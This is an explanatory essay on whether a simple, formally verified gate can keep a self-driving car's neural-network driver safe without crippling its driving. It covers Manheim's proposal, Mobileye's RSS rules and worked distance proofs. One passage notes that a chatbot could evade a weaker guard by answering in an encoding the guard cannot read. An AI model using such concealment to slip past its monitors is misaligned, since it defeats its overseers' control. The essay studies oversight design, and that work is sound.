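# Can a safety gate on a self-driving car's learned driver be both provably safe and useful?

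## The proposed gate and the objection to it

Current designs for self-driving cars leave much of the driving to a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it on recorded or simulated driving until its outputs resemble good driving, and it then proposes what the car should do next. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the network will behave on a road unlike the ones in its training data. Some engineers and AI safety researchers therefore want to add a gate, a separate and much simpler program that checks every proposed action and blocks any it cannot show to be safe. They hope to prove mathematically that the gate works, which they cannot do for the network. Critics doubt that a car under such a gate could still drive well.

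### The parts of the car

Engineers commonly split the software into perception, planning and control. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to work out where the lanes run, whether an object is a parked van or a cyclist, and how fast each object is moving. Planning uses this information to predict what other road users will do and pick a trajectory, meaning a path and a speed along it for the next few seconds. Control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

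Companies differ in how much of the driving they leave to machine learning. Some use networks mainly for perception and write much of the planner by hand, while others train one network to go most of the way from camera image to trajectory. The *learned driver* is whatever machine-learned part proposes the trajectory or the command, and the gate sits between it and the controls. When the gate rejects a proposal, the car still has to do something, so every gate needs a fallback manoeuvre, usually braking to a stop.

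In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) describe a precedent from aviation. The Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller for performance alongside a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. This works well when control is the complicated part of the machine, but they point out that in a car, perception is more complicated and more error-prone than control.

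### Tests and proofs

Testing a self-driving car's safety by driving it and counting crashes takes a very long time because fatal crashes are so rare. Human drivers in the US average a little over one fatality per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car had the same fatality rate, p per mile, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be about e^(−pn), which drops below 5% only once pn reaches 3. According to Jackson and colleagues, the car would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality before anyone could be 95% confident that it has a lower fatality rate than human drivers.

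The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, pointed out in December 2025 in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list. A software update breaks that assumption, and Jackson and colleagues conclude that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. That seems a little strong, since a good driver is probably still good after a small update, but someone then has to argue for how much of the old evidence carries over.

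A proof starts from stated assumptions and shows that a conclusion holds in every case that satisfies them, including cases nobody thought to test. For example, if the car ahead never brakes harder than a known limit, and one's own brakes always deliver at least a known force, one can calculate a gap that is always long enough, and test driving would add nothing to the result. But the guarantee no longer holds if the road is icy and the brakes deliver less force than assumed. In *Safe AI for CPS* (cyber-physical systems, meaning software that runs physical machines), Fulton and Platzer say that reaching safety by testing alone is intractable. They value proof because it rules out large classes of error at design time and leaves less for the tests to find.

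Proving the network itself safe would remove the need for a gate, but it is much harder than proving ordinary software safe, which is already laborious. Jackson and colleagues report that the proof for seL4, a microkernel (the innermost core of an operating system) with about 10,000 lines of code, took about 200,000 handwritten lines and 25 to 30 person-years. AI systems can now write much of such a proof, so labour matters less than it did, but the number of cases to consider grows exponentially with the size of the network. A typical unit passes a positive number on and replaces a negative one with zero, which gives a prover two cases for each unit. Three hundred units give 2^300 combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a vision network has far more than three hundred units.

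Researchers have made progress on tools that prove properties of neural networks, which they compare in an annual contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) again compared the tools on scalability and speed, which suggests that they still struggle with size. They can nonetheless handle some large networks, and in an earlier round they proved properties of VGG16, an image classifier with well over 100 million parameters, as David Dalrymple (davidad) noted in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*. These were robustness properties, which typically state that the label stays the same if each pixel of a given photograph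 changes by no more than a set amount. Such a proof does not establish whether the label was right, let alone whether the car should pull out.

The missing specification looks like the more lasting obstacle. Jackson and colleagues observe that engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because nobody can write out which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. Without such a definition there is no statement to prove, however good the tools become. Partial results are still possible. Quanta Magazine (2024) described work by the computer scientist Sayan Mitra and his collaborators, who prove that a system is safe on the assumption that the uncertainty in its network's output stays within certain bounds, and then estimate statistically whether a given network meets them. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing these guarantees on a drone that lands on an aircraft carrier.

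### Manheim's proposal

In September 2024 David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, worked through the case of self-driving cars in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post defends the "guaranteed safe AI" programme, whose founding paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), argues that experimental tests alone cannot give AI systems adequate safety guarantees. Manheim tries to show something much narrower, that proof can be useful for one physical machine among unpredictable people. He admits that he picked a problem engineers have largely solved by other means.

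At the base, Manheim puts a verified kernel like seL4, for which engineers can prove that certain faults never occur and that each computation finishes within a known time. The time limit matters because a braking command can arrive too late to help. The sensors are the next layer. Nobody can prove that a camera will work, but hardware engineers routinely measure how often components fail, add error detection and spare units, and calculate a failure rate for the whole system. He would apply the same methods to the car's chance of missing another vehicle or a person.

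On top of these, he adds formal driving rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. RSS defines mathematically how a car must behave so that it never causes a crash. His text said "have" instead of "cause" until a commenter objected.

Together the layers limit the probability of a crash that the car causes. If the rules prevent such a crash whenever the car perceives the road correctly and the other assumptions hold, then its probability is at most the probability that the car misperceives the road plus the probability that another assumption fails, for example because the brakes are weaker than specified. The proof removes bad driving decisions as a separate source of risk but does not reduce the other two risks. Manheim acknowledges this, writing that engineers would not verify Newtonian physics, only that the car will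 not crash in some situation if Newtonian physics is correct.

Manheim grants that neural networks are poorly understood and fail in ways that are hard to characterise. His first remedy is to "externally gate the AI system with provable code". An unsafe AI system may drive, while simpler code that engineers have proved correct restricts its outputs to what the rules permit. The gate keeps the network in what he calls a "provably safe box", but he does not promise that the network will drive well.

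He also mentions two ways of replacing the network. Engineers could train a simpler, interpretable model to imitate it and verify that model, or they could build a driver from parts with provable properties. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark gave a toy example of extracting a verifiable program from a network. The network learns to add, and software then extracts its method as code that a machine can verify. The method is the one children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying. As far as anyone knows, a driving network contains no such simple method, and the argument over cars has centred on the gate.

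### The objection and the replies

The newsletter *September 2024 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) noted that most commenters complained about assumptions Manheim had left unstated. He then stated more of them and, prompted by the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, added "Modulo Assumptions" to the title. Dietterich holds that nobody can prove safety in an open world.

A commenter on the post predicted that anyone who tries to build such a gate will either have to restrict the outputs so much that the car cannot drive well, or fail to prove that the actions the gate allows are safe. The commenter stated this as a current belief, without an argument, and asked Manheim to explain why the approach could work.

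Driving is hardest when a good driver has to judge what other people will do, such as at a junction where someone on the far side is hesitating, or when a delivery van blocks the lane and oncoming cars have to let somebody through. A short, checkable program lacks that judgment. If it allows for anything the others might do, the car waits. The car can go if the program assumes they will behave reasonably, but then the safety of going depends on that assumption.

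Jackson and colleagues had described a version of this problem three years earlier. They wrote that a car's safety monitor should be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), tolerant (intervening only when the proposed action is a real risk) and sensitive (preventing collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions). A conventional monitor, they argued, can have any two of these properties but not all three. For example, a monitor that never lets the car move is perfectly sensitive, one that never intervenes is perfectly tolerant, and both are trivial to verify.

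They blame perception. Lidar pulses bounce off snowflakes, so a monitor that processes lidar data directly must distinguish snow from obstacles. A good algorithm for this is probably too complicated to verify. Without one, the car brakes for snow, and a crude one may filter out real obstacles along with the snow. They say RSS can be both tolerant and sensitive because it uses the car's full perception system, which also makes RSS unlikely to be verified. Their paper proposes a redesigned monitor that is meant to be tolerant, sensitive and verifiable. According to MIT CSAIL's project page, *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*, traditional interlocks show the same two failures in practice, often failing to intervene or intervening unnecessarily.

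Even people within the guaranteed-safe programme worry about excessive restriction. One of its leading figures, davidad, thinks his own much more ambitious scheme is most likely to fail through paralysis, where the AI system does nothing, though he thinks people can specify some valuable tasks without causing it.

Manheim replied that the gate was indeed the most challenging part and had unsolved problems, but he did not share the intuition that they were unsolvable. He then went through the five RSS rules. Roughly, they require a car to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, not cut in recklessly, not insist on its right of way, take care where it cannot see far, and avoid a crash when it can do so without causing another. Manheim wrote that the fifth is the hardest, but that the guarantee of not being at fault does not in general depend on it. The fourth mostly makes the other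 rules depend on how much the sensors can see. Right of way is very simple once the car has correctly detected that the rule applies, and a lane change needs only a simple formula for distance. As long as the car stays in its lane, the gate essentially has to limit its speed, which seemed to him very easy to check.

This is a fairly good reply to the second half of the objection. A speed limit that depends on the gap ahead is the kind of rule that people can prove things about, although any such proof depends heavily on the proviso that detection is correct. Manheim hardly addresses the first half. A rule can be easy to check and still leave a car unable to join a busy motorway, and he gives no driving results either way.

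Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has written with Tegmark on provably safe systems, conditionally agreed with Manheim. Omohundro commented that if people can choose precise, coarse safety criteria, formal gatekeepers between the AI and the actuators (the hardware that moves the steering and brakes) can enforce them. This is plausible because the criteria are coarse. A rule such as "never come closer than this distance at this speed" forbids some driving that would have been fine, but it is short enough to prove. Within such limits, the network still handles everything subtle, from the timing of a merge to courtesy at a crossing.

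A gate also suits cars better than some other AI systems. Another commenter accepted that a weak program can sometimes restrict a strong AI, but saw no particular hope of this for chatbots, because they can answer in an encoding that the guard does not understand. A car's trajectory is a short list of positions and speeds whose physical effect follows from mechanics, so the gate does not need to decode it.

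### The dilemma in terms of three sets

Manheim and the commenter partly talk past each other, because "restrict" and "prove" pull on different things. Take one situation on the road and consider three sets of actions open to the car:

- S, the safe actions. These keep the guarantee, the exact statement that the gate has to make true, provided that the assumptions hold.
- G, the actions that the gate provably allows.
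- C, the actions that a competent driver would choose.

A gate is sound if it allows only safe actions, so that G lies inside S. It is useful if G and C share at least one action in nearly every situation within the car's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and speeds its makers designed it for. G does not have to contain all of C or all of S. The share of S that G contains is the gate's permissiveness, and a gate with low permissiveness may still be useful.

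A gate can block a good action and still be useful. For example, a competent driver who comes up behind a slow lorry on a motorway might overtake or might ease off and follow. If the gate cannot prove the lane change safe in dense traffic, it blocks overtaking and allows following, which delays the passengers by a few minutes.

A turn across a steady stream of oncoming cars is a harder case. The competent actions are to wait or to go in a gap of reasonable length, but a gate that assumes the oncoming drivers may accelerate at any moment might only allow waiting. A competent driver would wait for half a minute, but not for ten minutes with a queue behind. A "situation" therefore has to include how long the car has already been there. Otherwise, a gate that never let the car leave its parking space could count as useful.

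"Nearly every" also has to be taken strictly. If G and C shared no moves in one situation in a thousand, and a trip across town involved 300 separate situations, about a quarter of trips would include at least one where the gate allowed no competent move.

The dilemma is that, for any gate simple enough to prove safe, G and C too often fail to overlap. The only way to restore the overlap is to let through actions that nobody has proved safe, though they may well lie in S.

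The defenders can defeat the claim with a single gate. They have to state its guarantee and assumptions, prove that G lies inside S, and show by measurement that a learned driver behind the gate still gets around competently. The assumptions must also hold on the roads where the car operates, because a proof that assumes nobody jaywalks doesn't establish safety on streets where people do. The critics have the logically harder task because their claim covers every gate that anyone could verify, so the failure of RSS alone would not establish it. They need a general reason, perhaps that any assumptions about other people weak enough to be true on a city street are too weak for the gate to permit a merge. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that no gate built so far is both sound and useful on ordinary city streets.

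## Choosing what the gate must guarantee

Which actions count as safe depends on the guarantee, so anyone building a gate has to choose a guarantee before they can prove the gate safe. No gate can offer the obvious guarantee, that the car will never have a collision on a public road, however good its software is.

### Why nobody can guarantee "no collision ever"

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced RSS, considers this guarantee first and rejects it. It defines an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. Its example is a car on a highway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If the car on the left suddenly steers into it, the car in the middle cannot avoid the crash. A gate could forbid the car to get into that position, but every highway with more than two lanes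 leads to it, so such a rule, in the paper's words, "amounts to staying in the garage". In terms of the three sets, S is empty as soon as the car joins traffic, so a sound gate cannot allow any action.

In *Motion Safety with People* (2015), Thierry Fraichard, a roboticist at the French research institute Inria, reaches the same conclusion more generally. He works with inevitable collision states, from which every possible trajectory ends in a collision. A car with a complete model of the future could avoid them all, and he reports strategies that provably do so. A car driving among people has no such model. It can cautiously plan around the reachable set of each person or vehicle, meaning every position they could get to in the time available. But these sets keep growing and eventually cover the whole road. Every state then counts as an inevitable collision state, and the planner finds no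 safe move. The car can instead assign probabilities to where people will go, which keeps it moving but only reduces the risk.

Fraichard's motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". Everyone who wants a proof has to follow it in some form, but they disagree about what to give up.

### RSS and the duty of care

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not guarantee protection against crashes that are somebody else's fault. They base their approach on the duty of care in tort law (the law of compensation for harm), which obliges people to take reasonable care not to injure others. Courts usually decide after a crash what was reasonable. RSS is an attempt to define it beforehand, in formulas a computer can apply.

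The authors set three goals for these formulas. They should be sound, meaning that they agree with how people interpret the law. They should be useful, so that the car drives with some agility and doesn't block traffic. And it should be possible to verify efficiently that a car complies. Efficient verification is hard because an innocent action now may lead through a chain of events to a crash much later. The authors therefore look for limits on the next few seconds of driving that protect the car for the entire future.

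Whether RSS is "sound" in the RSS paper's sense depends on what people think about crashes, and no proof can settle that. The word has a different meaning for a gate, whose soundness is a mathematical question.

The five rules are:

1. Do not hit the car in front. A formula gives the necessary gap from the two speeds, the reaction time and the assumed braking.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. There is a similar formula for the sideways distance, with some allowance for drift, since no car holds a perfectly straight line.
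3. Right of way is given, not taken. A car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction, if it has enough distance to do so.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

The fifth rule may require the car to break a traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line, but it never lets the car cause a milder crash to avoid a worse one. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, explains that judgments of severity are subjective and can miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the car that seemed better to hit.

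The rules rest on a definition of responsibility. Two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Each must then make a "proper response", which usually means braking at a set minimum rate once the reaction time has passed. A road user who fails to do so is responsible for any crash that follows. If all road users can see each other, every collision has at least one responsible party. The paper also proves that there are no collisions if everybody responds properly, a result it calls "utopia is possible". This is a useful check on the definition, since good rules should prevent crashes when everyone obeys them, but it only applies to a road where everyone does.

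In 2017, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz recognised that caution could make their rules, RSS, worthless. According to The Times of Israel's *Mobileye’s CEO sets out formula for safe and cheap self-driving cars*, they wrote that self-driving cars have to drive normally, which rules out making them crawl along or leave huge gaps to the traffic around them. Their example of an over-cautious reading of the law is a car that changes lanes only if nobody else has to adjust. In dense traffic no such gap appears, so the car stays stuck behind a parked lorry. RSS lets the car move over as long as the driver behind has room to brake at a reasonable rate. The manoeuvre is then safe only if that driver does brake, so the rules' usefulness depends on an assumption about somebody else.

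The same trade-off applies at blind junctions. If the car had to allow for a hidden vehicle moving at any speed, it could never pull out past the corner of a building, so it is allowed to assume that hidden vehicles stay below some maximum speed.

### Guarantees that give up something else

Fraichard's own proposal is passive safety, which means that if a collision happens, the car is at rest. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) credits the definition to Maček and colleagues. Passive safety assumes very little. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proved it for robots among obstacles that may move in any way below a known top speed.

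On an ordinary two-way street, however, a car that assumes so little can hardly move. Suppose it drives at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second, and brakes at 7 m/s². Even with instant reactions, it needs two seconds and 14 metres to stop. An oncoming car at the same speed covers 28 metres in that time. If the oncoming car might swerve at any moment, the self-driving car has to start braking when they are 42 metres apart, stand still until the other car has passed, and then do the same for the next one. To avoid this, the builder has to assume that oncoming drivers keep to their side.

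Passive safety also protects people rather poorly. A car that stops dead in the fast lane of a motorway satisfies it. Mitsch and colleagues write that a passively safe robot may still "go kamikaze" by stopping where others can't avoid it, and *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) calls the guarantee weak for the same reason. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove "passive friendly" safety, where the robot leaves others enough room to avoid the collision, but they have to assume a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for the others. In a further version, the robot is responsible for collisions at its front and sides but not for being hit from behind.

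They also proved that their safe robots can still reach waypoints and get through intersections under stated conditions. So a ground robot can be both provably safe and useful, at least in a simplified world.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines *legal safety* as never causing an accident while other road users do anything that traffic rules allow. The software it describes checks each intended trajectory on board and keeps a fallback ready. Legal safety permits much more than passive safety, because the gate doesn't have to guard against an oncoming car illegally swerving across the line. Co-author Matthias Althoff said in an account from his university (TUM, 2020) that the module caused no loss of driving performance in simulations of everyday traffic. That is encouraging for the defenders, although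 simulated drivers are easier to handle than real ones.

Legal safety does not cover crashes that start with somebody breaking the rules. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a national competition in China in which 20 self-driving systems drove on real roads among virtual traffic. More than half failed to yield properly to those with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings. A gate that assumes other road users obey the law could therefore fail around self-driving cars as well as around drunk or reckless humans. The study suggests that many systems represent other road users as physical objects without recording who has priority over whom. If so, those systems lack the information needed for a legal guarantee.

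The last alternative is a bound on the probability of a crash, whoever is at fault. This measures the harm people care about and lets the car do anything whose risk is low enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that society will want at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving, which they put at a thousandth of the human rate. A gate that judges ten actions a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so dividing that limit evenly allows each decision a risk of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. No model of human behaviour has been shown to be accurate at that scale. If the model underestimates how often cyclists turn without signalling, the calculated bound is false. RSS mixes the two approaches. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a proof that the planner never makes a blameworthy mistake and a statistical bound on sensing errors.

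### Habryka's objection to Manheim

Manheim based his case for provable safety on RSS, but the first version of his post overstated what RSS proves. He wrote that if other cars follow the law, cars under RSS will have accidents only when their sensors are wrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called this a total misrepresentation. He wrote that the road might be more slippery than the car estimates, or the software might misread the road's layout even with perfect sensors. He also said that RSS didn't mention pedestrians and that its definitions were hilariously oversimplified.

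Manheim answered that the paper covers pedestrians and unmarked roads, and that slippery roads belong with the failure rates engineers already calculate. He complained that Habryka had replaced a claim about causing accidents with a claim that no accidents would happen. Habryka pointed to the word "have", and Manheim conceded the point and changed it to "cause". He also added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out where there is no crossing, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning.

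RSS does cover pedestrians, though Habryka first said it ignored them. After looking at the paper, he partly accepted this, but he called its treatment of them "extremely cursory" and said it amounted to assuming that pedestrians follow RSS too. He thought the model might allow reckless driving near pedestrians if the car's assumptions about them were inaccurate. Manheim replied that pedestrians have priority on a residential street, and that the car must be able to stay outside a 50 cm circle around someone standing there.

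The details of the paper support Habryka. The 50 cm figure assumes that the pedestrian accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows down at the same rate. By itself, the condition lets a car pass 60 cm from a standing child without slowing, on the assumption that a child who starts to run will stop within half a metre. For someone already running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres, but the same parameters give about 5 metres. If a child is hidden behind a parked car, the paper says the self-driving car can assume that the child will not step out.

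Mobileye's public descriptions are more cautious. Insurance Journal's *How to Make a Driverless Car Blameless* (2017) reported that a car under the guidelines would pass parked cars slowly enough to stop for a pedestrian who suddenly stepped out. Mobileye illustrates the fourth rule with a school drop-off zone, where people drive extra carefully because children are unpredictable. Both versions fit the same formulas, which don't specify what speed to assume for a hidden person. A guarantee of "never causing a crash" can therefore require a car to pass parked cars very slowly or allow it to pass at normal speed.

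Habryka argued more broadly that RSS, like any formal analysis, proves things about a toy world. He considered the step from that world to real roads the central issue for provably safe AI, so a post defending the idea could not skim over it. Manheim agreed that the step is crucial and extremely difficult. But he thought Habryka was asking for something no driver provides, because nobody can both get where they are going and never hit a pedestrian who leaps out from behind an obstacle. He wrote that if a system is safe only when no damage occurs in any situation involving it, the only safe AI is a universal dictator that controls every outcome.

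That is a good answer to anyone who wants absolute safety. But Habryka mostly wanted the post to claim no more than the proof shows, and the corrected post roughly meets that standard.

### Who caused the crash

Another commenter doubted that Manheim could rely so heavily on the word "cause". If a saboteur pours oil on the road and a car slides into another, the saboteur is to blame. Blame is less clear if the oil came from a lorry that tipped over, or if the road was icy because the city salted it too late. Asking instead whether the car could have avoided the crash by acting differently doesn't help much, because it nearly always could have.

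RSS gives the odd answer that a car sliding on oil is responsible for the crash, even if someone else spilled the oil, because it failed to brake at the required rate. The definition lists what each road user must do and assigns the crash to whoever didn't do it, without tracing causes. This is enough for a gate, which needs only a set of allowed actions and the assumptions it may rely on. It is much less convincing as an account of fault, and the commenter doubted that such equations could ever cover the many rare situations that occur on real roads.

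In one of the paper's examples, nobody is responsible for a crash under RSS. A car follows another along a highway at a safe distance. The leading car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the follower, with traffic beside it, hits that vehicle. The follower did nothing wrong under RSS because it could assume that the driver ahead was keeping a proper distance. The leading driver broke the rules but was not in the collision. The paper considers requiring the follower to allow for a stationary car but rejects the idea, because at 30 metres per second, even with very hard braking, the follower would need a gap of about 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds, and highway drivers commonly keep less. That is a fair description of highway driving, but Mobileye's own page on RSS cites the two-second rule taught to new drivers, which requires a longer gap than the one the paper rejects.

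The commenter also suspected a motive, quoting a company document's claim that a "safety seal" would protect carmakers from "unreasonable and unwarranted liability". The suspicion has some basis. Intel, Mobileye's owner, promoted RSS in October 2017 as a way to bring certainty to questions of liability and blame. The authors wrote of formalising "accident blame" in the first version of the paper, and later renamed "blame time" the "danger threshold time". Shashua denies that they designed RSS to make manufacturers immune. He writes that human judgment includes avoiding accidents, not merely avoiding blame, and that a car would be at fault if it hit a vehicle blocking its way at a green light.

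He also invites critics to find a crash where RSS and common sense disagree about blame. Mobileye found none among 37 scenarios that US regulators had drawn from six million crashes, covering 99.4% of them. That test is rather coarse, because disagreements about blame tend to depend on details that vary within a scenario. The highway example may be one such disagreement. A self-interested motive would not make the proofs wrong, but it is a reason to examine the definitions closely, because a company could choose them to favor itself.

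### Whether a weaker guarantee escapes the dilemma

The second half of the dilemma is that a useful gate allows actions nobody has proved safe. If "safe" means that no collision can follow, every gate that lets a car into traffic allows such actions and every human driver takes them, so this is not an objection to gates in particular. A weaker guarantee makes S larger. For example, staying in lane between four other cars belongs to S under RSS but not under absolute safety. G can then grow with S and stay inside it, so the weaker guarantee avoids the dilemma as a matter of logic.

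But a builder who is free to choose the guarantee could choose one that rules out almost nothing, and then nearly any gate would be sound. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a model that never holds the self-driving car responsible would be useful but not sound in their sense. They guard against an empty guarantee by requiring the model to agree with ordinary judgment, but nobody can prove that it does.

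A more practical test is whether the guarantee rules out crashes that a careful driver would have avoided. RSS does well on rear-end collisions and reckless merges, but worse with someone waiting at a red pedestrian light. Under RSS, the car may approach at normal speed, and it is not responsible if the person steps out too late for it to stop. A careful driver who sees teenagers shoving each other at the kerb slows down, even with a green light. RSS's fifth rule requires an evasive manoeuvre only once the situation is dangerous, and only if one exists.

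The gate allows the car to slow down even where the rules don't require it, so a well-trained network could do so, but nobody has proved that it will. Preventing crashes that begin with somebody breaking one of the gate's assumptions therefore still depends on the learned driver's judgment. The defenders concede this to the critics, and how large a concession it is depends on how many serious crashes begin that way.

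## Proving a following-distance rule

A builder who has chosen a guarantee still needs a rule that provably satisfies it. The first rule of RSS, not to hit the car in front, is the easiest to prove. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with a single lane, where no car changes lanes or reverses. They then only need to work out how far back the rear car must stay so that it can always stop in time.

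### The safe distance

In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can without warning. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and it may even be speeding up during that moment because the learned driver had just decided to close the gap. Then it brakes too, but perhaps less hard. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still prevents a collision:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

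If the right-hand side is negative, d is zero. The symbols mean:

- v and u are the speeds of the rear car and the front car when the front car starts to brake.
- ρ (rho) is the response time, the longest the rear car may take before it starts to brake.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b is the least braking that the rear car applies afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking that the rule allows for in the front car.

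The formula follows from school mechanics. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). Likewise, the front car covers u²/(2B) before stopping. The rear car may speed up to v + aρ before it brakes, covering vρ + ½aρ². It then covers another (v + aρ)²/(2b) while braking. The gap the rear car needs at the start is its total distance minus the front car's.

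This compares only the places where the cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a collision on the way. It does so by assuming that b < B, which means that the front car loses speed faster than the rear car for as long as the front car is moving. If the rear car starts out slower, the gap grows at first. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster and the gap shrinks until the rear car stops. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, so checking those two moments is enough. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, goes through the possible patterns of the two speeds in four cases and calls the assumption that b < B crucial.

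While the gap is at least d, a gate built on this rule allows anything from full braking to accelerating at a. Once the gap falls below d, the car may still accelerate at up to a until the response time is over, but then it must brake at b or harder for as long as the gap is too short. If it stops and the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped. The front car has no duties towards the car behind, but the rule assumes that it never brakes harder than B.

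In this example, one car follows another, both at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with values that Hasuo quotes from a study that calibrated RSS on recorded driving. The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car covers 9.09 metres before it brakes and 117.05 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 56.25 metres. The safe distance is the difference between the two cars' stopping distances, about 69.9 metres, or 2.3 seconds of driving at the initial speed.

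Most of this gap, about 56 metres, comes from the assumption that the front car may brake twice as hard as the rear car. The computer's response time adds 9 metres, and the possible acceleration adds less than 5. The whole gap is somewhat longer than the two seconds that new drivers learn to keep, and on a busy motorway other drivers would probably keep moving into it. Milder assumptions shorten the gap a lot, but someone would have to justify them.

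### From one emergency to all future driving

The formula covers a single emergency, while the guarantee has to hold for as long as the car is on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues get from one to the other by induction, which here means showing that the car starts out safe and that each safe stretch of driving leads to another:

1. The rule forbids a stationary car to set off while the gap is too short, so the gap is safe when the rear car starts to move.
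2. As long as the gap stays at d or more, there is no collision, because the gap would have to fall below d before it could reach zero.
3. If the gap does fall below d, there is a first moment when this happens. At that moment the gap is almost exactly d, which is the case the formula covers. The car responds, and the calculation shows that it cannot hit the front car, even if that car brakes at B until it stops.
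4. The response ends when the gap is safe again, which leads back to step 2, or when the rear car has stopped, which leads back to step 1.

Every moment of the drive falls into one of these stretches, so the rear car never hits the front car. The gate compares the current gap with a number it calculates from the two current speeds, so it doesn't need to predict anything. Hasuo considers this a crucial feature of RSS, because it turns a question about the future into a condition a computer can check now. A gate that had to simulate what the front car might do over the next minute would be much larger and much harder to verify.

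Step 3 relies on the gap shrinking gradually and so passing through d, as it must in a single lane. On a motorway, another car can cut in and reduce the gap from 80 metres to 30 at once. The rear car must still brake, but the calculation no longer shows that it will stop in time. If it fails to stop in time, the driver who cut in is responsible under RSS's second rule.

### Checking one car at a time

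With more than two cars on the road, the rule still applies to them in pairs. For each other car, the gate calculates the highest acceleration the rule would allow if that car were the only other one on the road. It then applies the lowest of these limits, so that all of them are met. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shape calculation, presumably because lines from one's own car to each of the others form a star. The number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of other cars.

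This works because each limit sets a maximum on acceleration and none sets a minimum, so the car can always satisfy all of them by braking harder. It would no longer work if the rule also required a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, which many human drivers would think sensible. A car with a braking car ahead and a fast one behind would then have to brake and accelerate at the same time. No command can do both, so G, the set of actions the gate allows, would be empty.

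The gate would have to assess all the vehicles together to determine which duty takes priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this takes much more computing and needs a different kind of proof, since their induction relies on checking one pair of vehicles at a time. The following-distance rule therefore never requires a car to move out of the way of a vehicle about to hit it from behind. The gate lets the car speed up if there is room in front, but the learned driver decides whether to do so.

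### A collision halfway through braking

Comparing where the cars stop is enough only when b is smaller than B. The RSS paper uses this condition in its proof but doesn't state it in the result. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what happens when the condition doesn't hold. The work was part of a joint project between Intel and the safety company Edge Case Research to check and improve RSS.

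The formula can fail when a car with good brakes closes in on a lorry with poor ones. Suppose the car is doing 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² or more, while the lorry is doing 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² at most. With the other values as before, the formula gives a safe distance of 17.6 metres. But if the car is 18 metres behind when the lorry brakes, it hits the lorry after about two seconds, while both are still moving. According to the formula, the car should stop about 40 centimetres short of the lorry, but to get there it would have to drive into the space the lorry occupies and then drop behind it again by slowing more quickly.

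The correction that Koopman and colleagues give for this case boils down to a second distance:

e = (v − u)ρ + ½(a + B)ρ² + (v − u + (a + B)ρ)² / (2(b − B))

The first two terms are the amount by which the gap closes during the response time. At the end of that time, the rear car is faster than the front car by v − u + (a + B)ρ. This difference then shrinks at the rate b − B. The last term, which works like a stopping distance, is how much the rear car gains on the front car before their speeds match and the gap starts to grow again.

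The corrected safe distance is the larger of d and e, which makes it 20.7 metres behind the lorry instead of 17.6. The distance e applies only if the rear vehicle brakes harder than the front one and is still the faster of the two when it starts to brake. Both vehicles must also still be moving when their speeds match. If the front one has already stopped by then, the gap is smallest when both are at rest, so d is enough.

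How much this matters depends on how one interprets b. Hasuo interprets it as the hardest comfortable braking, which will rarely exceed another car's emergency braking. Koopman and colleagues interpret it as the braking that the car is at least capable of, which can easily be more than an old lorry manages. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves suggest a higher b for self-driving cars, arguing that these cars can brake more effectively than a typical human driver.

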